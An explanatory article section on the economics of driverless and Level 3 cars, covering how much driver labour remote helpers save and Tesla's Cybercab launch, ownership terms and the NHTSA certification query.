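A narrow domain limits how much time the system can free. If a half-hour commute includes ten minutes of slow motorway traffic, the driver gets back at most a third of it, and must still stay awake and able to take over within seconds. Widening the domain to faster roads would free more time, but the car would cover more distance during the warning. In ten seconds, a car travels about 590 feet at 40 mph and twice that at 80 mph.

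Level 3 gives the driver real freedom for part of a trip, which Level 2 never does. It also requires the maker to solve much of the braking problem, because the car has to stop for a tree in the road by itself. A company that has done that may prefer to go on to a driverless service, which saves the whole cost of a driver.

### How much driver labour each arrangement saves

A supervised car saves no driver labour, because it needs its own supervisor for the entire trip. Tesla's robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still carry supervising drivers. According to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, this is because of California's rules.

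If one remote helper covers n cars, the share of driver labour saved is

1 − 1/n

This is 97.5% with 40 cars per helper, and about 96% with the 23 moving cars per agent estimated for Waymo in February 2026.

In the example behind the 40-car figure, each car requests help every 10 miles. That is 100 times as often as Wentworth's car needs rescuing, yet his car saves no labour. Several cars can share a remote helper because each car brakes before requesting help, so the helper's reaction time matters much less. Wentworth allowed for this exception, in which one person oversees several tasks. Understanding the context remains a problem, as when a Waymo agent wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals.

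The formula also shows that labour savings shrink as each helper covers more cars. Going from one car per person to ten saves 90% of the labour, while going from 40 to 80 saves only another 1.25 percentage points. Once a fleet can share its helpers, reducing requests further may do more to prevent blocked streets than to cut wages. The formula leaves out the people who clean, charge and retrieve the cars. A power cut can also make every car need help at once.

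A private commuter saves their own unpaid hour at the wheel, so a shared helper is worth the value of what the commuter can now do with that hour, minus the helper's cost.

### Tesla's Cybercab

Passengers in Tesla's two-seat Cybercab cannot override it in the ordinary way, because it has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026 and added Dallas in November.

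Tesla is now also offering the car to selected private buyers for $29,990, with deliveries due to start in Austin in December. Buyers must also pay a $299 monthly subscription. Potter, in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*, estimates the ten-year cost at about $65,600 if the fee doesn't change. For someone who commutes an hour each weekday, the subscription costs about $14 per hour of freed time, or less after accounting for the maintenance it includes.

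The car drives only within Tesla's service areas in eight cities in Texas and Florida, and Tesla can change their boundaries. Someone whose office is just outside a boundary can't drive the car the last mile themselves. A buyer who wants to make the whole trip in one car could choose a supervised Tesla, but would have to watch the road.

Tesla's terms limit the Cybercab's value in ways unrelated to braking. According to *Tesla's Cybercab* (Muller, 2026), owners generally can't lend the car to anyone unless they ride along, though Tesla can approve exceptions through its app. A parent might therefore need permission to send the car to pick up a teenager, which is one of the main things a driverless car could do that a supervised one can't. Owners also need Tesla's authorisation to earn money from the car or sell it, and unauthorised sellers face a penalty of at least $50,000.

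Owners also have to buy their own insurance, even though Tesla's software does all the driving. Muller notes that it is unclear how Tesla and the owner would share liability after a crash. In a supervised car, the maker can argue that the driver should have braked, but it can't argue this if the car has no brake pedal.

NHTSA opened an audit query, AQ26002, on the day service began. US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and Tesla did so for the Cybercab instead of seeking an exemption as Zoox had. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) covers an estimated 1,000 cars. The agency is examining the data behind the certification and how much Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards don't apply to the car.

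One of those standards requires a foot control for the brakes. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the agency sent Tesla 21 requests, which it had to answer under oath, and also asked whether it had used temporary controls to certify the car. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. It marked its entire response confidential, so outsiders can't yet assess its reasoning.

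The query could decide whether Tesla may keep selling a car without pedals, but it concerns the car's equipment more than its driving. Adding a foot pedal would satisfy the brake standard but wouldn't improve how the software handles red lights.
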